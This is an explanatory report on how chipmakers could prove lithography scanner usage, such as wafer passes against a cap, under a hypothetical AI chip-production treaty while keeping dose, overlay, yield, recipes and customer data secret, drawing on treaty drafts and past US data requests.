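# Reporting lithography scanner use under a treaty without revealing trade secrets

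## Scanners, their records and the treaty problem

A lithography scanner is a machine that uses ultraviolet light to print one layer of a chip pattern onto a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. Every advanced chip goes through such machines dozens of times, and the most capable of them come from a single company, ASML of the Netherlands. If governments agreed to limit or track the production of advanced chips, such as those used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI), scanner use would be a natural thing to measure, and a treaty could require chipmakers to report it. But the machine records behind such a figure also contain settings and measurements that chipmakers keep from rivals and foreign governments. The task is to produce a figure from those records that outsiders can trust, without revealing the rest.

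### What a scanner does

Chipmakers build a chip layer by layer in factories called fabs. For each layer, according to ASML's annual report for 2025, the fab deposits a film of material on the wafer, coats it with a light-sensitive resist, prints the pattern in a scanner, bakes and develops the resist, and etches away the excess. Making a chip takes hundreds of steps and up to six months.

Inside the scanner, light passes through or reflects off a mask that carries the pattern, and the optics shrink the image onto a small patch of the wafer. The scanner then moves the wafer and prints the next patch, repeating this until the wafer is full. Exposing one wafer once on one scanner is called a wafer pass. A finished wafer needs many passes, so a count of "wafers" in a report could be misread by a factor of twenty or more if the report doesn't specify whether it covers finished wafers or wafer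 passes.

How fine a pattern a scanner can print follows from the Rayleigh criterion:

CD = k1 × λ / NA

CD is the size of the smallest feature the machine can print, λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) measures how well the optics gather and focus the light, and k1 is a factor the chipmaker can lower by tuning the process. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners, called immersion machines because they keep a film of water between lens and wafer, work at 193 nanometres with an NA of 1.35. Standard extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners work at 13.5 nanometres with an NA of 0.33. With k1 at 0.3 for both, the DUV machine can print features of about 43 nanometres and the EUV machine features of about 12 nanometres.

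A chipmaker can print finer features than the DUV limit allows by splitting one layer over several exposures, but this takes more masks and more steps. Advanced fabs use EUV for the most intricate layers and DUV for the majority. Someone counting passes might therefore record one EUV pass for a layer in one fab and three DUV passes for the same layer in another.

The two kinds also differ in who makes them. Only ASML has developed commercial EUV machines, each with more than 100,000 components. In *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, Low, Turner and Dean (2026) argue that forecasts of a Chinese equivalent at commercial scale should start from the late 2030s. China has an EUV prototype, but the machine had produced no chips by August 2026, according to James (2026) in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. In October China was still far behind ASML, as Jo (2026)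 reported in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*.

ASML competes with Nikon and Canon of Japan in DUV scanners, and The Straits Times (2026), in *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*, reported in July that a Shanghai company had begun making immersion machines for Chinese chipmakers. Its output is small so far. James gives five machines a year, against ASML's 130. ASML's sales records are enough to list the EUV machines, but a treaty that covers DUV would need records from other makers too. Older machines also make the list harder to compile, because ASML estimates that about 95% of the systems it has sold in the past 30 years are still in use, many of them with a second owner.

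### What a scanner records

Logs differ between models and fabs, but they contain broadly the same kinds of data. Some entries identify the job by its batch, wafer, mask and recipe of settings. Others give times, including start, finish, waiting and breakdowns. Logs also record the settings themselves, such as dose and focus, and the measurements the scanner takes as it works, such as the height of the wafer's surface and the position of its alignment marks. Finally, they record corrections, which can be finely detailed because, according to ASML, lithography is the only step in which a fab can make adjustments chip by chip as it goes. A lot record is the log entry for one batch of wafers, usually 25.

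Three quantities in or around these records matter most to a rival.

Dose is the light energy delivered per unit area of wafer, in millijoules per square centimetre. A lower dose takes less time to deliver, so a chipmaker whose resist needs less light can print more wafers an hour on the same machine. Research groups compete to lower the dose. The trade magazine Silicon Semiconductor (*Issue 3 2026*) reported that Imec, a Belgian research centre, had found a way to cut the EUV dose by baking the resist in added oxygen, and called it a "game-changer for throughput".

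Overlay is how accurately one printed layer lines up with the layer below. If the lines of one layer miss the contacts of the next, the chip fails. Good overlay takes long tuning, which a competitor would like to skip.

Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. The fab measures it in later testing, not with the scanner, and links the result to the scanner's log by batch number. Yield largely determines what a working chip costs to make, so a competitor or large customer who learned it would know a good deal about the chipmaker's margins.

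Counting wafer passes requires none of the three, only some of the entries that identify the job and the time.

### Why a treaty might ask for usage figures

The most complete treaty text so far comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of AI far beyond human ability. Article VI of the draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) covers chip production. An international technical body would coordinate monitoring of fabs and key chipmaking inputs. Where monitoring is not feasible, production of AI chips would stop. Paragraph 7 would allow a council, at first just the United States and China, to cap the number of AI chips made each year, so that no country could stockpile enough to race ahead after leaving the agreement.

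A cap needs a number that outsiders can check, but the draft leaves the monitoring methods to a future annex. Lithography comes first in its list of chipmaking equipment, and its notes suggest EUV machines as one of the first inputs to monitor. Article VI contains no request for scanner usage figures, however, so the case for reporting them has to rest on what the other methods miss.

Most proposals call for inspection. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) proposes visits to fabs to establish how many chips they make and of what kind, and *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) gives a maximum number of chips as an example of a rule that inspectors could verify. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) rate the physical inspection and continuous monitoring of fabs as highly feasible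 within a year. They include inspectors, cameras, staff interviews and inventory audits, partly to check a fab's claimed capacity. The rating assumes political will on the scale of the American response to the attacks of September 11, 2001, and Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of their estimates. They give the tracking of materials and equipment, including EUV machines, only a medium feasibility rating and a timeline of one to three years.

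*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes inspections of fabs and data centres as deployable now, but also as labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. An inspector who visits a fab in March learns little about its activity in June. Scanner usage figures would cover the months between visits, and inspectors could check those figures at the next visit.

They would also allow the kind of bookkeeping that Scher and Thiergart describe for data centres. An operator keeps a register of how its AI chips have been used, lets others verify it, and then shows that too few chip-hours remain unaccounted for to hide a forbidden training run. The same reasoning applies to scanners, though nobody seems to have worked out the details. A chipmaker would declare its output. Each product needs a certain number of scanner passes per wafer, so the declared output implies a total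 number of passes, with an allowance for test wafers and rework. If the scanners ran many more passes than that, the chipmaker would have to explain the excess.

The number of passes does not identify the type of chip, because the same scanner may print a phone processor in the morning and an AI processor in the afternoon. Scher and colleagues argue that finished AI chips are easy to tell apart from other chips by features such as their large high-bandwidth memory and their circuits for multiplying matrices. A usage total would therefore supplement a count of finished chips but could not replace it.

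*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), which predates all of these, comes closest to proposing scanner accounts. It sketches a regime, explicitly not as a policy suggestion, in which fabs would file accounts of their chips and chipmaking machines and have instruments on their production lines. The accounts would cover which machines exist and where they are, but not how heavily they are used. That omission matters under a production cap, because an inventory would list twenty idle scanners the same way as twenty busy ones.

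The need for such figures also depends on which chips a treaty covers. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) judges that secret fabs cannot make frontier AI chips today, because a plant that large and complex could not feasibly be built covertly. If a treaty also covered simpler chips, covert fabs could make them, and in that case the paper recommends tracking chipmaking equipment as well as chips. DUV machines, which several companies make, do most of the lithography for these simpler chips.

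### Four parties and a conflict

Four parties have a stake in a scanner report. The chipmaker runs the machines and owns the records. The dominant chipmaker is TSMC of Taiwan, which Scher and colleagues estimate makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips for AI. The toolmaker, ASML in the case of EUV, builds and services the scanners and already receives some data from them. The inspectorate receives and checks the declarations, which are the production or usage figures that a party formally reports under the treaty. The last group is the other states, which signed the treaty because they do not trust one another. They will want to know that the inspectorate's answer is right, and some have chip industries that would benefit from seeing the records.

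This last group creates the central difficulty, a conflict between transparency and security. Data detailed enough to convince a suspicious government could often harm whoever hands them over. If a chipmaker gave the inspectorate every lot record, outsiders could recompute any total, and a year of records would be hard to fake consistently. But outsiders could also see the dose for each layer, follow a new process as its overlay improved, and estimate how many wafers each customer had ordered. If the chipmaker instead sent a single number for the year, it would reveal almost nothing, but nobody could tell whether the number was true.

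Some totals are harmless enough to publish. ASML told investors that by the end of 2025 its customers had run more than 400,000 wafers on High NA, its newest type of EUV machine. That figure combines several chipmakers' output over the machine's whole history. Readers have to take ASML's word for it, which may be enough for investors but would not be for a rival government.

Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their proposed agreement, and *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* notes that directly inspecting chipmaking machines might raise stronger concerns about information security than inspecting new chips. These concerns may even determine whether there is a treaty. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) argues that the political feasibility of AI agreements can depend on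 how well states can verify them, and a chipmaking state that expects to lose its lead through verification has a good reason not to sign.

No such treaty exists. The closest diplomatic step came in September 2026, when the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026) and to set up a channel for AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). Neither limits chip production. Two months later, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, still described the available verification mechanisms as varying in maturity and needing more research and testing.

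No one appears to have published a protocol for reporting scanner use without revealing trade secrets. The closest work, *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026), recommends neutral third-party verifiers and ways of sharing fab data that preserve privacy, but it addresses whether someone has tampered with a chip during design or manufacture, not how many wafers a fab has printed. Components for such a protocol exist in other fields, including cryptographic commitments, which fix a record without showing it, and proofs about hidden data. Applying them to scanners is new design work, with no track record in any fab.

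### The example fab

A fictional fab with 20 EUV scanners, all ASML's NXE:3800E model, makes the quantities easier to grasp. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, says in the company's 2025 report that this model processes 230 wafers an hour. In this example, each scanner runs at that speed for 60% of the year and spends the rest on maintenance, waiting and repairs. The 60% is a round guess and isn't based on a real fab.

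| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Running hours per scanner | 8,760 × 0.6 | 5,256 a year |
| Wafer passes per scanner | 5,256 × 230 | about 1.2 million a year |
| Wafer passes, whole fab | 20 × 1.2 million | 24 million a year |
| Lot records, whole fab | 24 million ÷ 25 | 960,000 a year |

That is some 2,600 lot records a day, far too many for inspectors to read one by one even if the chipmaker allowed it.

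Even a small percentage error in estimating a fab's passes corresponds to many wafers. If a finished wafer needed 20 EUV passes, again an assumption, 1% of the example fab's yearly passes would be enough for 12,000 finished wafers. An estimate can easily be off by more than that. The product pages of the same ASML report list the NXE:3800E at 220 wafers an hour instead of 230, a difference of about a million passes a year for the example fab, or some 52,000 finished wafers. An inspectorate that multiplied running hours by rated speed would face that uncertainty even if nobody cheated, so it would want the scanners' own pass counts.

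A treaty might ask for exposure-hours, the time a scanner spends exposing wafers. Every report in exposure-hours has to state whether it includes handling time, which is spent loading each wafer, measuring it and moving it into place. At 230 wafers an hour, each wafer takes just under 16 seconds, including handling. Counted this way, the example fab logs about 105,000 exposure-hours a year. If handling took up a third of each cycle, the same fab could leave it out and truthfully report 70,000 for the same work.

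## Deciding what must be proved and what must stay secret

An inspectorate can't check a duty such as "keep production below the agreed limit" until someone rewrites it as a statement about particular records. The wording determines which data the chipmaker must provide. A cap on wafer passes requires only the wafer count from each lot record. A cap on passes for AI chips would also require identifying the product, which would reveal a good deal about the customer.

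### Four claims about scanners

Four claims about scanners cover most of what treaty proposals require of fabs, though no published proposal states them explicitly. Let w be the number of wafers in one lot record, and let T be the sum of w over all lot records from all declared scanners in a year. In the example fab, T is 24 million passes.

The least revealing claim is that the total T does not exceed a cap C (T ≤ C). If the cap were 25 million, the inspectorate would learn that the example fab had stayed within it, but not whether the fab had made 24 million passes or 10 million. This claim would suit the limit on annual output in the draft by Scher and colleagues. Such a limit would probably apply to a whole country, so the total might combine several chipmakers' records, and no chipmaker will want the others to see its share.

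A treaty that requires declarations needs a stricter claim, that the total equals the declared figure D, or T = D. The chipmaker uses the same wafer counts but discloses the total. The inspectorate can then compare it with a count of finished chips, which it couldn't do with only a "yes". The declared figure must be neither too low nor too high, because a chipmaker may have a reason to overstate it. Suppose an inflated declaration leads inspectors to conclude that each finished wafer takes 22 passes when it takes 20. The fab could later hide a tenth more output within totals that look normal.

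The chipmaker can prove both claims while revealing the least if the treaty counts every exposure, including those for test wafers and redone faulty layers. Exempting these exposures, which a negotiator might think fair, would require the chipmaker to show which passes were tests, and it could hardly do so without showing recipes or product names. A flat allowance for tests and rework would be somewhat less accurate but would reveal much less.

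A total can also match the submitted records and still leave out a scanner. Say the cap is 23 million passes and the example fab has made 24 million. If it leaves out the records for one of its 20 scanners, the total drops by 1.2 million to 22.8 million, which is below the cap, and every record it submits is genuine. So the chipmaker also has to prove that its records cover every declared scanner for the whole period. For this it needs the list of serial numbers, the start and finish time of each job, and a running number on each record so that a missing record leaves a gap in the numbering.

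The claim must also cover downtime. Each scanner in the example fab spends about 3,500 hours a year not printing. If the fab secretly ran all 20 machines for a tenth of those hours, it would gain about 1.6 million passes, enough for some 80,000 finished wafers at 20 passes each. A log that stops during "maintenance" would hide those passes. The claim also covers only the scanners on the declared list, so it would miss an undeclared machine unless that machine turned up in the toolmaker's sales records.

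The last claim is that a particular scanner stood idle. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests satellite imagery and electricity monitoring to confirm that a fab has shut down. Those methods suit a whole plant but would be poor at detecting whether one scanner in a busy fab was running. Missing lot records wouldn't prove the scanner was idle either, since the chipmaker could have deleted them. The scanner would have to keep logging its status throughout the idle period, ideally with a running count of exposures that stays the same from start to end. A single scanner falsely reported idle for a week could make 38,640 passes at full speed, enough for about 1,900 finished wafers.

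The threshold for calling a machine idle may need to be above zero. EUV machines need frequent upkeep, and engineers may want to expose a few test wafers after servicing one. A treaty could define idle as fewer than, say, 100 passes a month.

### What each secret is worth, and to whom

Chipmakers guard some kinds of data more closely than others. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Secure Data Sharing Becoming Critical For Chip Manufacturing*, Eli Roth, a product manager at the chip-testing equipment maker Teradyne, ranked test data about the chips themselves as the most sensitive, followed by process data for wafers and then data on equipment health. Yield comes from test data, while dose, overlay corrections and recipes are process data. A pass count looks most like equipment health data.

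This is one manager's impression, and an older industry document suggests otherwise about usage. The International SEMATECH Manufacturing Initiative, which chipmakers set up to work on shared manufacturing problems, published guidelines for protecting secrets inside fab machines. According to CIOL, the guidelines list run rates as intellectual property, alongside recipes and diagnostic data. So a treaty designer shouldn't assume that usage figures are harmless just because they contain no chemistry or physics.

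The harm from a leak depends on who receives the data. A rival chipmaker wants to save time and money, a foreign government may want to help its own industry or damage another country's, and the toolmaker sells to all the chipmakers. What follows is mostly reasoning about motives, since such leaks rarely become public.

A rival that learned the exposure dose for each layer would know how sensitive a resist the chipmaker had got working in production, and could stop testing less promising ones. A foreign government could pass the figure to its own chipmakers and estimate how many wafers an hour the fab could print in an emergency. ASML would learn how much a customer stood to gain from a brighter light source, and could price the upgrade accordingly. Hiding the dose field may not keep the dose secret, because the scanner's speed depends partly on dose and some totals reveal speed.

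Overlay corrections partly reflect how earlier steps, such as depositing and etching films, have bent or stretched the wafer, so a rival could learn something from them about steps that the scanner doesn't perform. A government that followed them over several months could see when a new process was becoming ready for mass production. ASML can legitimately use some of this data to track how its machines drift, but the chipmaker worries that a correction method it developed at its own expense might appear in the next software release for all customers.

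The Korea Daily's *CHIPS Act money may not be worth the trouble* describes yield as a key indicator of a chipmaker's manufacturing capability. Rivals could use yield data to undercut the chipmaker's prices, and a foreign government could use it to estimate the supply of working chips from a wafer count. ASML would learn which customers were struggling and might pay for its help.

The treaty's drafters could also inadvertently reveal a chipmaker's yield. Proposals tend to limit the number of chips, and converting a chip limit into a pass limit requires a yield. Suppose a treaty allows a million chips, each wafer holds 60 of them, and each wafer takes 20 EUV passes. At a yield of 50% the fab needs about 667,000 passes, and at 80% it needs about 417,000. If the inspectorate set the pass limit from a chipmaker's true yield, anyone who saw the limit and knew the chip's size and number of layers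 could calculate the yield. The parties could avoid this by applying one agreed yield to everybody, though a fab with a higher yield could then make more chips than they intended.

**Recipes.** The recipes for every layer would reveal much of the lithography process. A rival would gain the most from them, but a hostile government might also use them for sabotage. *Securing Fab Data* (2026), by the industry association SEMI, summarises a presentation by NY CREATES, an American chip research organisation, which warned that attackers with access to fab data could alter processes or undermine the product. Someone who knows the correct settings can better judge which small change would ruin wafers without attracting attention. ASML presumably knows a lot about how customers set up its machines, but a full set of recipes would also show it the order and purpose of the layers.

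**Customer identity.** A scanner's log may contain no customer names, but anyone who also has the fab's order book could identify customers from the batch and mask numbers. Rivals would learn whose business to pursue. A foreign government would learn which companies depend on the fab, and could use that to target sanctions. ASML has less use for the names, though it might like to know whose demand was behind a fab's next expansion.

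**Utilization** is the share of a fab's capacity in use, and it's awkward because the treaty requires information very close to it. A customer who knew that a fab was running at half capacity would demand a discount, and a rival could use the figure to time a price cut. Walter Ng, then a vice president at the Taiwanese chipmaker UMC, told Semiconductor Engineering that preventive maintenance can significantly affect a fab's capacity and that fabs don't want to share how they schedule it. An inspectorate would need that schedule, among other things, to rule out hidden production during downtime. ASML could use utilization to judge when a customer would need more machines. A foreign government would want to know a fab's spare capacity because it determines how quickly production could increase if the treaty collapsed.

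No design can completely hide utilization from a body that receives exact totals. At 230 wafers an hour, 20 scanners running nonstop all year would make about 40.3 million passes, so anyone who sees a declared total of 24 million can calculate that utilization was about 60%. A proof that the total is under a 25 million cap reveals only that utilization was no higher than about 62%. If the treaty's only purpose is to enforce a cap, the chipmaker therefore has a good argument for proving that it stayed under the cap without declaring a figure.

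The table shows how far each claim would let outsiders see.

| Claim | Data needed | Inspectorate may see | Other states may see |
|---|---|---|---|
| The total stays under the cap | Wafer count in every lot record | Yes or no | Yes or no |
| The total equals the declaration | Wafer count in every lot record; declared total | The declared total; whether it matches | Whether it matches |
| The records cover every declared scanner | Serial numbers; record numbers; start and finish times; downtime | Serial numbers; whether the log is complete | Number of scanners; whether the log is complete |
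| A scanner stood idle | Serial number; status log and exposure count for the period | Serial number, dates, yes or no | Yes or no |

In every row, the chipmaker keeps dose, overlay corrections, yield, recipes and customer names to itself. The toolmaker receives no new information, although it may have to confirm the serial numbers of the machines it sold. The third row is the hardest to arrange because the job times and downtime that make a log convincing also reveal the maintenance schedule. The inspectorate would have to confirm that the log was complete without reading it.

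### How chipmakers have answered governments

No government is known to have demanded scanner records of this kind, but two American requests for other fab data show where chipmakers resist.

The first came in September 2021, during a worldwide chip shortage. The US Commerce Department wanted to find bottlenecks and any hoarding, and gave companies 45 days to answer a questionnaire. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Request for Public Comments on Risks in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2021) asked chipmakers about their technologies, annual sales, delivery times and stocks. For the products with the largest backlogs, it asked for the top three customers and each one's share of sales. It also asked whether companies had spare capacity and what kept them from using it. None of the questions concerned dose, overlay or yield.

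The department let companies mark pages as confidential if they justified the secrecy, cited a legal authority for it and also filed a public version. Many companies were still unhappy. SupplyChainBrain's *Top Global Chipmakers Resist Biden Bid for Supply Chain Data* (2021) quotes TSMC's general counsel, Sylvia Fang, as saying that the company would not hand over sensitive information, "particularly client data". South Korea's trade ministry expressed concern about the scope of the request. The Japan Times reported fears in China that Washington would use answers from TSMC and others to sanction Chinese firms.

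The Semiconductor Industry Association (2021), the industry's main American trade group, told the department in writing that customer identities are often secret by contract and that production levels are proprietary. It added that disclosure "could be extremely damaging" to the companies and that it was unclear how the department meant to use the answers. The objection about production levels applies directly to scanner reports, since a pass count is a kind of production level.

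Answering was formally voluntary. But *Top Chipmaker TSMC Rebuffs U.S. Request for Supply Chain Information* (Caixin, 2021) reports that Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said on the day the request came out that the government might use the Defense Production Act to force companies to comply. She repeated the threat on the day of the deadline and said every major chipmaker had promised to comply.

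They complied but limited what they disclosed. As Bloomberg reported, TSMC left out all customer-specific information. Samsung also disclosed nothing about its customers, citing its contracts and saying that it had consulted the department first. After its own talks with the department, SK Hynix submitted what it considered consistent with keeping its clients' trust, but did not say publicly what it had left out. So the companies withheld customer identity even under threat of legal compulsion, and the government seems to have accepted this, at least from Samsung.

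The U.S. Department of Commerce still got useful information. Its *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* reports more than 150 responses, including from nearly every major chip producer. Median demand for the chips that buyers highlighted was as much as 17% higher in 2021 than in 2019. Buyers' median stock of the hardest-to-get chips had fallen from 40 days to less than five. The department named the types of chip in shortest supply and identified a lack of wafer production capacity as the main bottleneck.

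Both medians describe chip buyers, though, and the department published no comparable figure for any chipmaker's output. The same page cites a Semiconductor Industry Association figure that fabs ran at over 90% utilization from the second quarter of 2020 through 2021. Although the association had called production levels proprietary, it published this industry-wide average because its members wanted to protect the figures for individual companies.

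A median was good enough for the department, which was looking for bottlenecks and had no particular reason to think companies were lying about them. An inspectorate would have to assume that some might be lying. The department also went back to companies whose answers lacked detail. A rival government under a treaty would not have that informal leverage over a foreign chipmaker.

The second dispute arose in March 2023, when the Commerce Department published guidance for companies seeking subsidies under the CHIPS and Science Act, a $53 billion programme to bring chipmaking to the United States. Applicants had to submit data including wafer numbers, operating rates, yields and prices, according to KED Global's *Samsung, SK Hynix asked to swallow tough pill over US CHIPS Act* (2023). An executive at a Korean chipmaker called some of the requirements "hardly acceptable".

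The official documents require less detail than the press accounts suggest. CHIPS for America's *Pre-Application Financial Model White Paper* (2023) describes a spreadsheet with fields for the monthly number of wafers, the price and the speed of the ramp-up. It has no separate fields for utilization or yield, which applicants may discuss only when explaining the wafer number. Applicants didn't have to use the spreadsheet.

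For full applications, CHIPS for America's *Guiding Principles for Full Application Financial Model* (2023) went further, with a worked example that has separate assumptions for capacity, price, utilization and yield for each type of wafer. Applicants were "not bound" to follow it, and Gibson Dunn's *CHIPS Act Update* (2023) told clients that they could use their own financial models. But the guidance warned that a submission without enough detail could lead to further questions and delay. A company competing for billions of dollars might reasonably have read that warning as a requirement. A later CHIPS for America template, for suppliers to the chip industry, did include explicit lines for utilization and yield.

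It's hard to tell how much of the anger was about data, because the same rules also made subsidised companies share profits above an agreed threshold with the government. An industry official quoted by KED Global said this took away what the subsidy gave. The figures were also only forecasts for planned plants. Chipmakers would probably object more strongly to handing over a scanner's records, which show what a working fab has achieved.

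### What fabs already let ASML see

Chipmakers share more with the company that repairs their scanners. ASML monitors its machines in customers' fabs through secureWISE, a private network that connects equipment makers to their tools. In *A World-Wide-Secure-Web* (Gerhardt, 2025), an ASML engineer says the company has used the network since 2005 and that the network supports all of ASML's equipment. ASML uses it to download data on a schedule or on demand, track performance around the clock and view a machine's screen.

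The secureWISE network was in more than 90% of the world's fabs for 300-millimetre wafers, the standard size for advanced chips, according to PDF Solutions (2025), the American data company that was then buying it for $130 million. Later that year, Abegglen (2025), in *Secure Remote Connectivity in Semiconductor*, counted over 300 connected sites, including plants that package and test chips, and said that Intel was adopting the system worldwide.

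Its terms are a useful precedent for a treaty. PDF Solutions explains that a secureWISE server in each fab checks who is connecting, limits what they may do and logs what they did. According to PDF Solutions' *Secure Remote Access to Semiconductor Equipment*, the fab's own administrators decide which users may reach which machine and control access to recipes and process data. Remote engineers can run only commands from an approved list, and the fab can replay their sessions. ASML can take control of a machine's screen only after the operator agrees.

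Within those limits, a toolmaker can see quite a lot. PDF Solutions advertises daily collection of log files from all of a toolmaker's machines worldwide and regular reports on each machine's status. Gerhardt's slides don't list which log entries ASML takes, but regular status reports alone would give it a fair idea of how busy each scanner is. ASML says it cannot access its customers' proprietary data (Taipei Times, 2024). If both points are right, ASML already has something close to a usage figure without the recipes, which is roughly the division a treaty needs.

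Chipmakers accept this because a remote engineer can often start work on a fault sooner than one who has to fly in, and a stopped machine can cost them thousands of euros a minute, according to ASML. Toolmakers whose remote help is worth less to the fab may get less data. Aftkhar Aslam, who runs the chip data company yieldWerx, said in Semiconductor Engineering's *Zero-Trust Data Sharing Architectures Redefining Chip Manufacturing* that fabs typically give even the most powerful equipment makers, especially those that make deposition and etching machines, little or no access to information.

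Much of this evidence comes from companies that sell or use secureWISE, which have an incentive to describe it as safe and popular. Even so, Abegglen complains that many in the industry still believe the only safe policy is to allow no access. The NY CREATES presentation listed vendor access among the highest risks to fab data, because fabs often can't see what vendors are doing and give them more privileges than they need.

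The Taipei Times reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that ASML could shut down its EUV machines remotely and had reassured Dutch officials of this when they discussed a possible Chinese invasion of Taiwan. China would therefore be unlikely to accept ASML's link as a neutral source of treaty data. An inspectorate could instead run its own channel on the same terms, with the fab controlling access and keeping the log.

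It would still need to offer the chipmaker something in return, since it doesn't repair scanners. If a treaty halted AI chip production wherever monitoring wasn't feasible, as Scher and colleagues propose, a credible report would keep the fab running, which is worth more to the chipmaker than a quick repair.

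## Choosing totals that reveal little and still expose cheating

An inspectorate that only enforces a cap may need just a proof that the total is below the cap, not the total itself. Where other treaty duties require a number, negotiators have to decide what to count, how many machines each total covers and how often the chipmaker reports it. The choices that make cheating easier to spot also tend to reveal more about the fab to outsiders.

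### Passes, hours or idle time

The chip industry usually counts each wafer once. The OECD measures a fab's capacity in wafer starts per month, converted to 8-inch wafers. Chipmakers know this unit well, but it doesn't measure scanner use, because a wafer with 20 EUV layers counts the same as one with none.

Counting wafer passes solves that problem. The scanner can count them itself, and the count doesn't depend on how fast the machine runs. The treaty would need separate totals for EUV and DUV, because one EUV pass can replace several DUV passes.

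Exposure-hours are a poor basis for a cap because they measure machine time rather than output. A fab that switches to a resist needing 30 mJ/cm² instead of 40 can expose a third more wafers in the same exposure time. Faster machines have a similar effect. ASML says its NXE:3800E processes 230 wafers an hour, against 160 for the previous model, so a fab that upgraded its scanners could make 44% more passes under the same cap on machine-hours. One advantage of hours is that inspectors might be able to check them roughly from the fab's electricity use.

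Idle time gives the same information as running time. Twenty scanners have 175,200 hours a year between them, so anyone who knows how long they were idle can work out how long they ran. Idle time can help show that one particular scanner was off, but as a total for a busy fab it has all the faults of running hours.

| Reported figure | What it reveals on its own | How a fab could make more chips without changing the figure |
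|---|---|---|
| Wafer passes | Output; utilization | Cut test wafers and rework; give more passes to the capped product |
| Exposure-hours | Utilization, roughly | Lower the dose; install faster scanners |
| Idle time | Utilization; maintenance, if reported by scanner | Lower the dose; install faster scanners |
| Broad band of passes | Rough size of output | Produce up to the top of the band |

Passes are the best of these for most treaty purposes. Asking for hours as well, as a cross-check, would be a mistake.

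### How two harmless totals reveal the dose

A chipmaker could reasonably regard its yearly passes and its yearly exposure-hours as harmless. Together they give an estimate of its dose. Dividing the hours by the passes gives the average time per wafer, t, which has two parts:

t = t0 + A × D / P

Here t0 is the handling time, A is the exposed area of the wafer, D is the dose and P is the power of the light that reaches the wafer. The second part is energy divided by power: giving the area A a dose D takes A × D of energy, and the light supplies it at the rate P. Anyone who knows the machine can rearrange the formula and solve for the average dose:

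D = P × (t − t0) / A

Suppose the example fab reports 24 million passes and 70,000 exposure-hours, and the hours leave out handling, so t0 is zero. Each pass then took 10.5 seconds. The exposed area is about 700 cm², nearly the whole surface of a standard 300-millimetre wafer. If 2 watts of light reach it, or 2,000 millijoules a second, the dose was 2,000 × 10.5 / 700 = 30 mJ/cm². Had the fab reported about 93,300 hours for the same number of passes, each pass would have taken 14 seconds and the dose would have been 40 mJ/cm².

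The 2 watts is only an assumption, but a rival that owns the same model can measure the real values by timing two batches at different known doses. The extra seconds for each extra millijoule per cm² give A/P, and the time left over is t0. ASML's presentations also give reference speeds. *EUV Industrialization* (Maas, Lercel and colleagues, 2023) lists 160 wafers an hour for the older NXE:3600D and at least 220 for the NXE:3800E, both at 30 mJ/cm².

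Including handling time in the reported hours makes the dose only slightly harder to calculate. With the numbers above, an outsider who misjudged t0 by one second would get the dose wrong by about 3 mJ/cm².

Differences in light power between machines are a bigger source of error. Maas and colleagues show an NXE:3600D reaching 185 wafers an hour, also at 30 mJ/cm², with a more reflective mirror collecting the light. An outsider who saw the speed rise from 160 to 185, didn't know about the mirror and ignored handling time would conclude that the dose had fallen to about 26 mJ/cm².

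The result is also an average over every layer the scanners printed. Averaging gives some protection to a yearly figure for a whole fab, but much less to weekly figures for single scanners. If a scanner printed only one layer all week, its hours and passes reveal the dose for that layer.

The totals published under a treaty should therefore give passes or hours, but not both for the same machines and period. Idle time and average speed count as hours for this purpose. The inspectorate will also have to check the job times in the log without receiving a total that would let it calculate average speed.

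Other pairs of figures cause similar problems. Dividing passes by wafer starts gives the average number of passes per wafer, which reveals something about how a chipmaker builds its chips. The number of wafer starts may already be public. Design & Reuse's *Semiconductor Capacity Utilization Rising* (2014) estimated utilization from the wafer shipments and capacity that TSMC and UMC then published every quarter. If a treaty published TSMC's EUV passes, anyone could divide them by shipments like these. The resulting average would be crude, because TSMC also makes older chips without EUV, but a steady rise would still be informative.

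Anyone who knows a fab's total passes and finished chips can estimate its yield. At 20 passes per wafer and 60 chips per wafer, the example fab's 24 million passes could produce 72 million chips if every chip worked and no pass went to tests or rework. If the fab declares 57.6 million working chips, its yield is about 80%. The inspectorate can't avoid learning the yield, because it would find hidden output by comparing passes with finished chips. But other states don't need both numbers, and the inspectorate could tell them only whether the two agree.

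### How many machines, and how often

The example fab would send in 1,040 figures a year if it reported weekly for each scanner, but only four if it reported quarterly for the whole fab. The weekly figures would show when each machine was down for service and how quickly production on a new process was growing, neither of which needs to be published for the treaty to work.

Fine detail helps inspectors catch cheating, though. In the earlier example, a scanner falsely reported as idle made 38,640 passes in a week. That is about 8% of the whole fab's passes for that week, but only 0.6% for a quarter and less than 0.2% for a year. Inspectors comparing the fab's report with other records, such as deliveries of blank wafers, would have a fair chance of noticing the difference in a weekly figure and almost none in a yearly one. An inspector standing beside a scanner can also compare its counter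 with a figure for that scanner, but not with a national total.

The chipmaker can keep records for each scanner and lot, sealed so that it can't change them later, and report only coarse totals. Inspectors would open a few of the detailed records when they had a reason to.

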